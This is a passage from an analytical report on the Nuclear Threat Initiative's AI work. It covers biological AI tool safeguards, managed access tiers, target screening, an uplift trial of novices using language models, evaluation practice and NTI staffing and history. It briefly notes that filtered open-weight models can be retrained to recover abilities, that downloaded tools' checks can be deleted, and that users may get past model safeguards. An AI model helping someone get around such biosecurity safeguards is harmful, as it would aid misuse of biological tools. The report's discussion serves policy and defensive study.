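NTI displays the figure on its website without a source. Its wording closely matches a 2025 finding from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI models. In *Announcing Expanded Biology AI Coverage*, Villalobos and Atanasov reported that fewer than 3 percent of more than 360 biological models, or about ten, had any safeguards. Their examples of safeguards were filtering training data, evaluating risks, refusing certain requests and controlling access. They prioritized recent models leading in capability, scale or scientific impact, and found that the most capable ones tended to have more safeguards.

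A later, larger count, Epoch AI's *Expanding Our Analysis of Biological AI Models*, covered 1,196 models released since September 2024 and found documented safeguards in 3.2 percent. Among the leading general language models it included, such as GPT-5.2, 95 percent had safeguards, compared with 1.4 percent of the other models.

The published percentages imply that about 17 of these other models had safeguards. About six of them had left dangerous sequences out of the training data, and only one filtered requests or outputs during use. Software did most of the cataloging, and staff checked every model recorded as having a safeguard. This check would catch safeguards the software had recorded by mistake but not necessarily ones it had missed, so the true share could be somewhat higher.

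The figure is good evidence that developers of biological tools rarely think about misuse, but it doesn't measure how much danger goes unaddressed. Nearly half the models in the larger count design proteins or small molecules, often for purposes such as drug discovery. Many biological tools pose little risk, and a model that predicts whether two proteins will interact may not need any safeguard. The share of high-risk tools without safeguards would be a more useful figure. Epoch AI also didn't test whether the safeguards worked.

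Sentinel Bio, the funder whose Claire Qureshi belongs to the Forum, paid for both counts. It also paid for NTI's main proposal on safeguards.

### Leaving dangerous data out of training

NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024) suggested, among other measures, excluding virus and toxin data from training. A model trained without such sequences should be worse at designing them. The developers of both Evo 2, a successor to Evo, and the open version of the protein model ESM3 have done this.

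Filtering should make models less useful to people who study viruses for good reasons, such as researchers who predict how an emerging virus will behave to help design vaccines. In one benchmark test, Evo 2 and other large models predicted the effects of viral mutations less well than specialized tools. Filtering may explain part of Evo 2's result, but general-purpose models also did worse than specialized ones on tasks unrelated to viruses.

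Filtering can also be undone if a developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), because a skilled user can then train the model on the missing data and recover the ability. Filtering therefore hinders ordinary researchers more than it hinders determined experts. It makes most sense for general models whose users seldom need virus data, and much less for vaccine research tools. Other specialists would control the data instead. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary, describes a proposal in *Science* on governing biological data as complementary to NTI's work on the tools.

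### Controlling who can use a tool

Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, propose matching access to risk. They interviewed six developers and funders about existing controls and then 15 people about a draft framework. Their central distinction is between giving someone a copy of a model and letting that person use it through an application programming interface (API), which sends requests to the model on the developer's computers. A developer can monitor or close an API but cannot take back a published model.

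| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether proteins interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of protein or DNA sequences that nobody has tested in a laboratory | Identified users with a relevant affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one virus used in gene therapy | Identified users with a reason to need it | Identified users with a relevant affiliation |
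| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens and checked against new laboratory data | Identified users with a specific project | Identified users with a reason to need it |

At level 2, a developer might only confirm an email address and an institution. At level 4, the developer would also check funding documents or call a colleague who knows the project. DNA suppliers already run similar checks, though they ask for more when an order looks dangerous.

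Such checks can favor established universities over new or poorly funded ones, particularly in the Global South. One interviewee wanted a person to make these decisions instead of software, but that costs money. A small laboratory whose staff change often may struggle to manage even a simple registration system. Restrictions also make it harder for other scientists to reproduce a result or improve a model. Carter and Butchello would count both as legitimate reasons for access, and they want funders to pay for computers and shared platforms. An API could widen access for researchers without powerful computers or programming skills.

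Assigning the levels may be the hardest practical problem. No established method exists, and many developers have no biosecurity expert to ask. A developer who wants others to use and cite a tool also has some reason to rate it low.

Commercial experience suggests that access controls are feasible but can fail. OpenAI restricts GPT-Rosalind, its biology model, to approved users. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to vetted cybersecurity partners, yet the press reported unauthorized access within days, according to the spring scan. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, warned in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that AI agents might help people use specialized tools with less expertise, replicate the tools or get around their safeguards.

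### Checking requests

Screening a tool's output is difficult because a new protein may resemble nothing in nature, and nobody can reliably predict what it will do. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, conclude that content restrictions are poorly suited to biology. They propose checking users instead, with a three-tier system modeled on banks' anti-money-laundering rules.

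*AI Can Design New Proteins. It's Time to Build Real Biosecurity Guardrails*, by Yassif, Teran and Palmer, describes a different approach that NTI has tried. Some tools design proteins that attach to a target the user chooses. NTI's software checks the target before the tool creates anything, and uses a protein model to judge similarity of function as well as sequence. This is an easier problem because specialists already know many of the targets that matter for human health.

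Medicines act on many of the same targets, so a strict filter could block drug research, while a loose one could miss something harmful. Yassif and colleagues call their version an early proof of concept and acknowledge that the list of targets needs work. A user who downloaded an open tool could also delete the check, so screening is not much use without some control over access. NTI has separately developed a standard for the kind of design metadata the Forum's working group had discussed.

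### Does AI help beginners in the laboratory?

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported the largest public trial of this question in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading language models and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked without instruction for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their five tasks represented the skills needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence, and the trial used a harmless virus. Staff judging the results did not know which group had produced them.

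Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks, which was the main measure, so AI gave no detectable advantage. More of the group with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8 versus 55.3 percent), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was significant (79.7 versus 62.5 percent), but one such result among several tasks could be due to chance.

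Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. Participants with AI also got further through nearly every procedure. The team devised these analyses after the trial, so they are weaker evidence than the main result.

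Hong and colleagues planned the trial for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but fewer participants succeeded. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its main result is therefore evidence against a very large effect but does not rule out a smaller one that would still be worrying.

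NTI took the trial as a sign that tacit knowledge, the skill people learn only by doing, remains a major barrier, but the details only partly support this. Growing cells depends heavily on tacit knowledge, yet beginners did better at it than the researchers expected, with or without AI. They struggled with a task that required AI to analyze DNA sequences, and the models often got the sequences wrong. Better software could correct such mistakes without anyone gaining hands-on skill.

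Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and people who used AI more did not do better. The models dated from mid-2025. GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the study ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. Four hours of training may also have been too little for participants to use the models well. On the other hand, a real attacker would have to find materials and set up a laboratory, and the researchers did both for the participants.

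The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio helped pay for the trial, and each had a representative on the advisory board that authorized publication. The funders had no authority over the design, and the team registered its main measure in advance. A biosecurity funder might also have preferred a more alarming result.

### The sceptics, and what newer models change

The trial gives sceptics a good argument, because language models had passed written virology tests at an expert level, but beginners who used them did little better at practical work. Epoch AI's *Do the Biorisk Evaluations of AI Labs Actually Measure the Risk* concluded that existing evaluations were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. It still found Anthropic largely justified in adopting stricter safeguards, because the evaluations made the danger plausible and could not rule it out.

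NTI's spring scan includes two other studies. In one, people with AI completed more laboratory tasks, but the study was too small to be conclusive. In the other, AI helped people substantially with computer-based biology tasks. The trial doesn't fully match that result, since its clearest benefit was in growing cells, a hands-on task, and the models often got DNA sequences wrong. These studies don't yet show which kind of work AI helps with most.

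The reply is that the models have improved since. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, presents an index that combines several tests of biological ability, and the scores rise clearly from one generation of models to the next. SecureBio also created the virology test on which AI outperformed most experts in 2025. The index supports the claim that models know more, but the trial showed that higher scores may not turn into practical help.

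According to the spring scan, Anthropic and OpenAI both judged in April 2026 system cards, the documents in which developers report their tests of a new model, that their newest models could meaningfully help people with some technical background but could not replace an expert in developing a new catastrophic weapon. Anthropic rated the catastrophic biological risk from Mythos Preview with its safeguards in place as "very low but not negligible". SecureBio was unsure how well GPT-5.5's safeguards would resist attempts to get around them.

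These are developers' judgments of their own products, although neither company gains much commercially by calling its model dangerous. They also concern people with some training. Hong and colleagues excluded such people, so their trial does not settle whether the danger both companies now describe is real. The trial has even less bearing on safeguards for biological design tools, whose users are mostly skilled. Repeating it with 2026 models and adding a group of trained biologists would do more to settle the argument than another written test.

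### Making evaluations comparable

Until someone runs such trials, companies and governments have to rely mostly on capability evaluations, and evaluators often test the same model differently. NTI gives the example of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works on a problem before answering. Changing it from "max" to "high" can change the score, but evaluators don't always report which they used. The instructions, tools and number of attempts can matter too. Two laboratories could therefore appear to disagree about a model only because they tested it under different conditions.

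On SecureBio's index, some newer models score below older ones in the same family because they refuse dangerous questions. A low score may therefore mean either that the model lacks an ability or that its safeguards work, and the difference matters if a user gets past the safeguards. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* introduces a separate test for safeguards, which scores models on refusing dangerous requests while still answering legitimate ones.

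NTI | bio and Concordia AI convene the AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice, which aims to resolve such differences. Its participants come from organizations that test AI models in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States. SecureBio, which provides technical input, also belongs to a consortium that will develop biological evaluations for the European Commission.

The group's plan distinguishes three kinds of study: capability evaluations; safeguard evaluations, which test whether controls block harmful help; and uplift studies, such as Hong and colleagues' trial, which measure how much AI improves people's performance. None of them measures biological risk directly. To assess risk, an analyst must also specify who the attacker is, what obstacle that person faces, and whether the AI removes it. If an attacker's main difficulty is getting materials, a higher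 score on a knowledge test may change the risk very little.

NTI expects four initial products:

- a research agenda, which could include studies of how test scores relate to the results of uplift studies
- a classification of evaluations with common terms
- a template for reporting how an evaluator tested a model and how uncertain the result is
- an exercise in which participants decide what they would do about the same finding

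The exercise is the most original of these. Two organizations might see the same score and make opposite decisions because they interpret the evidence differently, have different attackers in mind or accept different amounts of risk. The exercise should show which reason explains the difference. Experts consulted for the spring scan had complained that the field kept producing evaluations without first deciding how much risk was acceptable. The group could show where organizations disagree about this, but it has no mandate to set a limit.

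When NTI announced the group in August 2026, it promised to publish findings and voluntary reporting conventions. It has published none so far and has given no dates. Participants may discuss only public information, so they can't explain a difference between two results if it comes from a setting a company has kept private, though they can recommend that companies disclose the setting. The template will therefore matter only if developers use it, and the first sign of that to look for is an American and a Chinese developer reporting their biological tests in the same format.

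## Who led the work: existing staff, outside hires and departures

NTI changed most of the people in charge of its AI work between the spring of 2025 and the summer of 2026. It got a new chief executive and new heads of its nuclear policy and biology programs, and FutureSafe's first head left without a named successor. Jake Jordan, who now oversees the Forum and its evaluation group, has run NTI | bio since March 2026. The people who stayed were mostly one level down and had generally done other work at NTI before taking up AI.

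### Fifteen people behind the programs

The table lists people who ran the programs or wrote for them, except the chief executives. Existing staff already had another post at NTI when they took up AI, and outside hires came to run a program or join a new one. The others advised or wrote as fellows, consultants or outside authors. Andrew Hebbeler fits none of these groups because he had worked at NTI earlier and returned only as a member of the Forum.

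| Person | Group | Role and background | Joined NTI | AI work | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isabelle Williams | Existing staff | Senior director for nuclear policy; earlier at security policy institutes | Unknown | 2025 FutureSafe study, 2026 article on fail-safe reviews | At NTI in September 2026 |
| Patricia Jaworek | Existing staff | Director for nuclear policy; law degree, former NTI intern | 2020 or later | 2025 study | At NTI in November 2025 |
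| Hayley Severance | Existing staff | Deputy vice president of NTI \| bio; epidemiology, Defense Department | May 2018 | The Forum and other AIxBio projects | At NTI |
| Jaime Yassif | Existing staff | Vice president of NTI \| bio; biophysics, Open Philanthropy | 2019 | Led the AIxBio work | Former staff |
| Andrew Hebbeler | Earlier staff | Senior director at NTI \| bio; infectious disease research, State Department | About 2020 | Forum member from CEPI | Former staff |
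| Dimitri Kusnezov | Outside hire | Head of FutureSafe; physics, Energy and Homeland Security departments | Early 2025 | Ran FutureSafe | Former staff |
| Paul Dean | Outside hire | Vice president for nuclear policy; State Department lawyer | May 2025 | Heads the team that includes Williams and Jaworek | Vice president |
| Jake Jordan | Outside hire, returning | Vice president of NTI \| bio; chemical engineering, work for DARPA | 2018 to 2020, then March 2026 | Oversees the Forum | At NTI |
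| Kevin Park | Outside hire | Program associate at FutureSafe; master's in international security | Unknown | 2025 study | Left by November 2025 |
| Douglas Shaw | Adviser | Senior adviser to FutureSafe; university administration, arms control | Unknown | 2025 study | Adviser in November 2025 |
| Jill Hruby | Fellow | Former director of Sandia National Laboratories | Unknown | 2021 paper | Left, later ran the US nuclear weapons agency |
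| M. Nina Miller | Outside author | Former NTI intern | Unknown | 2021 paper | Unknown |
| Pravin Rajan | Outside author | Quantitative trader, founder of a machine-learning company | No NTI post given | 2025 study | Unknown |
| Nikki Teran | Consultant | Background unknown | Unknown | Forum working groups, first horizon scan | Active in 2026 |
| Sarah Carter | Consultant | Policy consultant | No staff post | 2023 report, 2026 access framework | Active in 2026 |

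NTI's announcements of new staff are often undated, and its biographies usually describe a person's earlier career more fully than their years at NTI. The missing dates matter most for Williams, because without them it is unclear how long she worked on nuclear policy at NTI before she turned to AI.

### The change at the top

Ernest Moniz and Joan Rohlfing led NTI while it built up its work on emerging technology. Moniz joined in 2017 after serving as energy secretary. Rohlfing was on the founding staff and became president in 2010. When NTI announced that both would step down in 2025, it credited them with extending its mission to AI and emerging technology over the previous eight years. Moniz also counted this among the achievements of his tenure, according to Intelligence Community News' *Christine Wormuth named NTI president and CEO*.

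Rohlfing planned to leave in June 2025 and start a company with her son that would use AI to reduce nuclear risk. NTI did not name the company. She had been enthusiastic about using machine learning for this purpose since at least 2021. FutureSafe's study came out five months after she was due to leave. Shaw and colleagues thanked her for her contributions and for "the conversations and encouragement that led to it".

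Mike Mullen led the board's search for new leadership while Moniz stayed on as chief executive. Christine Wormuth took over on November 17, 2025. NTI says she has worked in defense policy for more than 30 years, including in a senior post on the National Security Council staff and for two years as under secretary of defense for policy. She also ran a RAND center with more than $30 million of research and, as secretary of the army, oversaw a $186 billion budget. Little of her career involved developing AI, though NTI says she made innovation and new equipment a priority in the army. FutureSafe's study appeared the month she arrived, so the interviews and most of the writing were finished before she could have influenced them.

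Moniz had been chief executive, and Rohlfing had been president and chief operating officer. Wormuth became both president and chief executive. Carmen MacDougall, who had held leadership posts at NTI for 16 years, later became chief operating officer. Moniz remained a co-chair of the board.

Wormuth, Kusnezov and Dean all held senior posts in the US government during the Biden administration, Dean as a career official. Their knowledge of government was recent, but some of their contacts were probably less useful under the next president. NTI has since added Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, to its board as an honorary member. Young chairs the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created to study how biotechnology will affect the Defense Department. This gives NTI a link to a commission much like the one FutureSafe proposes that Congress create for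 nuclear security.

### Dimitri Kusnezov

Kusnezov is the only person NTI is known to have recruited specifically to lead AI work. He studied physics and mathematics at Berkeley, took a doctorate in theoretical nuclear physics at Princeton and taught at Yale for more than a decade. He then moved to the Department of Energy, where he directed the Advanced Simulation and Computing program, which uses supercomputers to simulate nuclear weapons. He was also chief scientist of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that runs the US nuclear weapons complex, and later a deputy under secretary for AI and technology. From September 2022 to January 2025 he was under secretary for science and technology at the Department of Homeland Security.

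His experience suited NTI's plans for FutureSafe. He knew the weapons laboratories, had managed public research on AI, and had created government programs involving companies and philanthropies, which was useful because NTI wanted partners among technology companies. In NTI's announcement of the program, Moniz said he had "worked closely with Dimitri at the Department of Energy". Hiring a known colleague let NTI start quickly with someone it trusted, but it also tied the new program closely to a chief executive who left within the year.

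NTI has not published the date when Kusnezov left, but several documents narrow it down:

- Early in 2025, NTI introduced him as vice president for science and technology and head of the new program.
- In a newsletter of November 20, 2025, three days after Wormuth started, NTI still called him vice president of FutureSafe and promoted his article on why the United States does not need explosive nuclear tests.
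- By June 18, 2026, NTI's *Dimitri Kusnezov, PhD* had him among its former staff.

He therefore left between late November 2025 and mid-June 2026, after 10 to 17 months. NTI has given no reason. He and others left after Wormuth arrived, but the timing doesn't show why he left.

NTI has not named a successor either. Its August 2026 job listings had two openings, neither at FutureSafe. It is unclear which job is vacant, because NTI used two titles for him, one for FutureSafe and a broader one for science and technology, and has not said whether the broader post still exists.

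Two other people had FutureSafe in their titles when the study came out. Kevin Park, a recent graduate and former South Korean marine infantryman, was already a former program associate, and Douglas Shaw was a senior adviser. Williams and Jaworek, who also wrote the study, belonged to the nuclear policy program. FutureSafe was therefore very small and relied on another team for much of its writing. This helps explain how NTI could keep publishing about AI and nuclear weapons after Kusnezov left, since Williams wrote the September 2026 article from her post in nuclear policy.

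### The nuclear side: policy people who took up AI

In 2021 Hruby wrote NTI's main paper on AI in nuclear systems as the Sam Nunn Distinguished Fellow. She had run a weapons laboratory, and NTI lost that expertise when she returned to government.

The staff who continued the work had policy backgrounds. Williams has two degrees in international studies from the University of Leeds and worked at three research and policy groups before NTI, including the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. At NTI she was working on the role of nuclear deterrence and on Horizon 2045, a joint project on how nuclear weapons and other global threats are connected. Jaworek studied law in Hamburg and transatlantic affairs in the United States and Belgium. Before NTI hired her as a program officer, she had interned there and worked at the NATO Parliamentary Assembly and CRDF Global, a nonprofit.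 Her work at those two organizations covered NATO deterrence and threats from emerging technologies.

Shaw had spent most of his career at universities and had been senior associate provost at George Washington University. In the Clinton administration he worked on securing nuclear material in Ukraine and on the indefinite extension of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Rajan, a former US marine and Rhodes scholar, was the study's only author from business. He had founded FreemarketsAI, which applied machine learning to financial markets.

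Dean, who heads the nuclear policy program, is a treaty lawyer. He was legal adviser to the US delegation that negotiated New START and later served as the US commissioner on the body that carried out the treaty. His last government post was acting assistant secretary of state for arms control. NTI did not mention AI when it announced his appointment, but his experience is relevant because governments have promised human control of nuclear weapons without agreeing on how to verify it, and few people have worked on both the wording of an arms control treaty and the disputes that follow.

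Research fellowships have brought in younger people, some of whom studied new technology well before NTI had an AI program. Scoville Fellows can work in any of NTI's programs. Sylvia Mishra joined the nuclear policy program as a Scoville Fellow in March 2018, and NTI listed emerging and disruptive technologies, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and South Asia among her subjects.

### NTI | bio: from threat reduction to AI

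Four people who led NTI | bio or held senior posts there had all worked on two government projects, the Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program and the Global Health Security Agenda. The first, named after Sam Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar, began by helping former Soviet states secure or destroy nuclear weapons and later also worked on biological dangers.

- **Beth Cameron**, an earlier vice president of NTI | bio, directed the Pentagon's office for the Nunn-Lugar program and helped launch the health agenda from the White House, according to The Cipher Brief's *Elizabeth (Beth) E. Cameron, PhD*.
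- **Jaime Yassif** worked on oversight of the Nunn-Lugar program at the Pentagon and on the health agenda at the Department of Health and Human Services.
- **Hayley Severance** wrote policy guidance for the program's biological branch and led the Pentagon's work on the health agenda, as NTI's *Hayley Severance* records.
- **Andrew Hebbeler** helped extend the program into Africa while he was at the State Department and worked on the launch of the health agenda, according to NTI's *Andrew Hebbeler*.

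They also knew one another. In NTI's *Diverse Voices in Global Biosecurity*, Hebbeler says that Cameron hired him at the State Department. These shared careers gave NTI | bio people who were used to persuading foreign officials and laboratories to accept safeguards, but may also have narrowed the team's range of views, as none of the four came from an AI company.

Yassif was in charge when the work on AI grew. She has a doctorate in biophysics and had been the first program officer for biosecurity at Open Philanthropy, where she recommended and managed about $40 million in grants. Some of that money helped create the Global Health Security Index, which NTI now lists among its projects. She had also worked with NTI earlier. NTI's *Jaime Yassif, Ph.D., Named Vice President, Global Biological Policy and Programs* says she joined the staff in 2019 and was a senior director and lead scientist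 before her promotion. The announcement mentions biotechnology and pandemics but not AI, so she seems to have taken up AI after she came to NTI.

Jaime Yassif stepped down as vice president at the end of 2025 and then advised the team as a consultant, according to NTI's page *Jaime M. Yassif, PhD*. NTI now lists her as former staff, affiliated with Technology Governance Solutions, LLC, and has published no reason for the change. Her consulting may have eased the transition, but the team had no permanent head for about two months or more, and NTI has not said who ran it during that time. Severance, the deputy vice president, had been there since 2018 and provided the most obvious continuity.

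Hebbeler had less to do with AI at NTI. Cathy Gwin, a senior director of communications at NTI, reported that he joined while the organization was expanding its response to COVID-19. He later moved to the White House science office and then to CEPI, where he became the first director of biosecurity. NTI doesn't mention any AI work during his time there. In the interview about his career, he said scientific training had helped him in policy mainly by teaching him to test ideas against evidence, and less through technical details about viruses. Since NTI | bio does not run a laboratory, this is a useful description of what it has looked for in scientists.

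Jordan has a doctorate in chemical engineering and expected to go into industry, but spent almost a decade supporting the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky military research. He told NTI that he came to wonder what would happen when someone used the new biotechnology in a way its developers had not intended. He joined NTI in 2018 and started BIRRI, the meeting series that later contributed to the Forum's design. In 2020 he left to manage contracts that supported DARPA. He also advised Operation Warp Speed, the American program to speed up COVID-19 vaccines, and helped create the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a health research agency modeled on DARPA.

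Jake Jordan oversaw contracts worth $400 million before he returned to NTI in March 2026, according to NTI's *Jake Jordan, PhD*. He has therefore spent more of his career helping to develop biotechnology than his predecessor, who came from grant-making and policy. NTI quoted Wormuth as saying that Jordan's experience is valuable as AI and the life sciences advance together. His published career history includes no AI development, but he has long worked with program managers who decide which new technologies to fund, which should help him judge whether a proposed safeguard is practical.

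He also has to hire a director for the AIxBio Global Forum, a job NTI advertised on its *Careers* page in August 2026. NTI did not say whether the job was new or someone had left it. A full-time director would make sense if NTI still wants the Forum to become independent, but the job was inside NTI | bio.

### What the job notices ask for

NTI's job notices show that it mostly hires people who know its existing fields and can manage programs, and expects them to apply that knowledge to new technology. When seeking Yassif's successor, NTI asked for recognized expertise in reducing biological threats and experience running complex global programs and raising money. It also required international experience. The salary was $250,000 to $280,000.

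NTI's search for a head of nuclear policy followed a similar pattern. In its job notice, *Vice President, Global Nuclear Policy Program*, NTI gave the "unprecedented pace of technological developments" as one reason the nuclear order needed a new framework, and sought "a seasoned professional" to design one. The notice may have led to the appointment of Dean, an arms control lawyer.

Junior posts are easier to get. NTI required a master's degree for a program associate or program officer at NTI | bio and offered $66,000 to $100,000. It paid interns $18 to $21 an hour in the summer of 2026 and accepted undergraduates with at least two years of study. An internship can lead to a career there, as it did for Jaworek, who rose to director. Internships also let NTI train its own specialists in AI policy. But a good software engineer can earn far more at an AI company, so NTI would have trouble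 hiring people who build the systems it studies.

The notices also help show when NTI added emerging technology to its mission. A May 2024 notice left it out, but the notice for *Senior Program Officer/Director, Global Nuclear Policy Program* included it by August 2025. The summer 2026 internship notice still used the older wording, so the change probably reflects how NTI described itself publicly more than what applicants needed to know.

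NTI also created jobs for presenting its proposals to governments. It announced that it had hired Alex Tiersky, who had held a series of posts in Congress and the White House, as its first vice president of government relations. In 2026 it was looking for a senior director for engagement with China, whose subjects would include emerging technology, nuclear weapons and biosecurity. These posts could matter a good deal for the AI work, because FutureSafe's two main recommendations need action by Congress and the Forum needs Chinese participants.

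### How many had built AI systems?

NTI clearly employed nine of the people in the table, and none of their published biographies mentions building an AI model. Kusnezov came closest, since he had managed AI and supercomputing programs for the Department of Energy. Among the other six people in the table, only Rajan is known to have founded a machine-learning company, and it is unclear from NTI's biography of him whether he wrote the software himself. Some of these people may have built models, since short biographies leave things out and little is public about Teran, Carter and Miller.

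NTI had some earlier experience with machine learning. Page Stoutland and Erin Dumbacher worked with Jason Arterburn to write up the 2019–2020 project on nuclear smuggling, and Stoutland also advised on the 2025 study. Using existing techniques to search trade records is a good introduction to what such tools can do, but it does not teach how a company trains a large language model or tests its safeguards.

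NTI has tried to fill the gap by interviewing specialists, hiring consultants and inviting outside experts to join its groups. This is sensible for much of the work. A policy expert can learn from a developer which controls exist, and can often explain them to a diplomat better than the developer would. Williams, for example, did not need experience building models to recognize that a leader might depend too much on one.

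This arrangement works less well when NTI has to judge a technical claim on its own. If a company tells the Forum that a safeguard would make its model useless, or that an evaluation is impossible, NTI needs someone who can tell whether this is true. Outside advisers can do that, but they may have ties to the same companies or be available for only one project. A permanent engineer would also remember why the team accepted or rejected earlier claims.

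The need has grown because NTI now makes software as well as studying it. Someone had to write the program that checks protein design targets, and someone has to maintain the AI agents NTI says it uses to track nuclear and biological risk. None of its published biographies of program leaders mentions this work. NTI may have engineers it does not list for these projects, or it may use contractors. The difference matters for FutureSafe's planned early warning system, which has to keep working after a contract ends.

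## How NTI's convening of governments and companies carried over to AI

For most of its history NTI did not need engineers, because it got results by bringing officials, companies and experts together until some of them agreed on a practice or paid for a new institution. It used four main methods before it turned to AI, and each has a well-documented case.

| Method | Case | Start | First lasting result | Time |
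|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private talks with officials | Global Dialogue on Nuclear Security Priorities | First meeting, 2012 | Governments form a contact group, 2016 | 4 years |
| Seed money that draws in governments | Uranium bank in Kazakhstan | Offer of $50 million, September 2006 | First uranium arrives, October 2019 | 13 years |
| A new professional body | World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS) | Idea put forward, 2005 | Launch in Vienna, September 2008 | 3 years |
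| Standards with industry | Screening of DNA orders | BIRRI begins, October 2018 | Independent body launches, February 2024 | 5 years |

The AIxBio Global Forum first met in April 2024 and FutureSafe began in 2025, so neither is late by these standards. A more useful question is whether the AI programs have what made the earlier cases work.

### Private talks with officials

In 2009 President Barack Obama announced that he would gather world leaders to discuss protecting nuclear material and plants from theft and sabotage. Four summits followed between 2010 and 2016. NTI started the Global Dialogue in 2012 so that officials preparing for the summits could test ideas privately. Diplomats call this format "Track 1.5" because officials and outside experts talk without formally negotiating. By late 2023 the Dialogue had held 16 full meetings with more than 200 participants, according to NTI's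 *Fostering Nuclear Security Leadership and Innovation* (2023). The Canadian government and three American foundations paid for it.

Participants worked on "gift baskets", the summits' name for pledges that a group of countries made together without waiting for everyone else. Norway sponsored one on reducing the civilian use of highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a bomb, and 20 other countries joined it in 2016. When the United States announced that the 2016 summit would be the last, participants suggested that a small group of countries continue the work. Governments set up the Nuclear Security Contact Group at that summit, and it met regularly until the pandemic.

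The Dialogue then turned to the main treaty on protecting nuclear material, which the treaty's members were due to review in 2022. Some developing countries suspected that rich countries were using security rules to limit their access to nuclear technology. NTI held six regional meetings in early 2021, four of them for Africa and Latin America, and the review ended in consensus. The final document welcomed the contribution of nongovernmental groups, which many governments had regarded as troublemakers ten years earlier. NTI says this recognition was a first.

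The Dialogue failed on issues where states had the most to hide or protect. A proposed pledge on plutonium stalled in formal negotiations. NTI also formed a study group on military stocks, which hold more than 80 percent of the world's weapons-usable material, but no pledge followed. This account comes from NTI's own review, and governments may have had other reasons for the steps they took. Still, the sequence from private discussion to a named pledge by particular countries is clearer than anything NTI can yet show for AI.

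The closest equivalents to the Dialogue are the workshops on fail-safe reviews on the nuclear side and the Forum in biology. The Forum includes a similar mix of countries, with similar concern about leaving some out. But participants in the Dialogue could take a proposal to a summit with a fixed date, and some of them were the officials who would negotiate it. Most of the Forum's named members cannot make commitments for a government.

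NTI and its partners have so far worked on the sidelines of AI summits. NTI launched its 2023 report alongside the British summit. IBBIS, the DNA screening body that NTI incubated, sent the head of its standards project, Sophie Peresson, to a side event of the AI Action Summit in February 2025. Nongovernmental groups were in a similar position at the nuclear summits, where they held a separate meeting.

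### Seed money for a uranium bank

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. A country that can count on buying fuel has less reason to build its own enrichment plant. Governments had discussed shared fuel supplies for decades without acting. The investor Warren Buffett, an adviser to NTI, had told Sam Nunn to come to him with "a big idea". Nunn proposed a reserve of low-enriched uranium, the kind most power stations use, under the control of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Opening the reserve with enough fuel to reload a large reactor three times would cost about $150 million.

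In September 2006 Nunn offered the IAEA $50 million of Buffett's money, on the condition that governments add $100 million and the IAEA approve the bank. According to NTI's *The IAEA LEU Bank* (2017), Nunn first suggested a one-to-one match, but Buffett wanted governments to give two dollars for each of his as visible proof of their commitment. Buffett also set a two-year deadline so that the money would not sit idle, and later agreed to three one-year extensions because NTI could show progress. The United States gave almost $50 million, and contributions from the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Norway and Kuwait brought the total past the target by March 2009.

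Getting permission was harder, because some IAEA members feared that the bank was a way to take away their right to enrich uranium. The agency had to assure them in writing that it was not. NTI's president, Charles Curtis, and his colleague Corey Hinderstein spent months meeting delegations. They knew that some governments disliked seeing a private group in this role, and on the day of the vote in December 2010 they listened from an empty office elsewhere in the building, although they had passes for the boardroom. The board approved the bank with 28 votes in favor, none against and six abstentions.

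Kazakhstan, the only country to offer a site, made its offer in 2011, but the agreement took until 2015. Nunn complained about the delay in a 2014 newspaper article. The bank opened in August 2017 and received its first uranium two years later. Welna (2017) reported in *Warren Buffett Backs Nuclear Fuel Bank In Kazakhstan* that Buffett's share of the funding was about a third and that the planned reserve was about 90 metric tons.

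NTI turned one donor's gift into a working institution funded mostly by governments. The institution's effect on the spread of enrichment is hard to measure because nobody can observe the plants that countries decided not to build. The United Arab Emirates, for example, had ruled out enrichment under its own policy.

NTI has not announced anything similar for AI. The method could work for biological design tools, because scientists need a place to use high-risk tools without downloading them, and Carter and Butchello have already asked funders to pay for shared platforms. A donor could offer a third of the cost of one if governments supplied the rest by a certain date, which would show which governments cared enough to spend money. But Buffett's gift was more than twice what NTI now spends in a year, so NTI would need a donor who could give a similar amount, and few people have both the money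 and the patience for a 13-year project.

### A professional body for nuclear security

WINS started smaller and with less money. Curtis suggested it at a 2005 conference of the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management, a professional association, according to World Nuclear News' *WINS for security cooperation*. The nuclear industry already had ways to share advice on running plants well, and he wanted something similar for the people who guard them.

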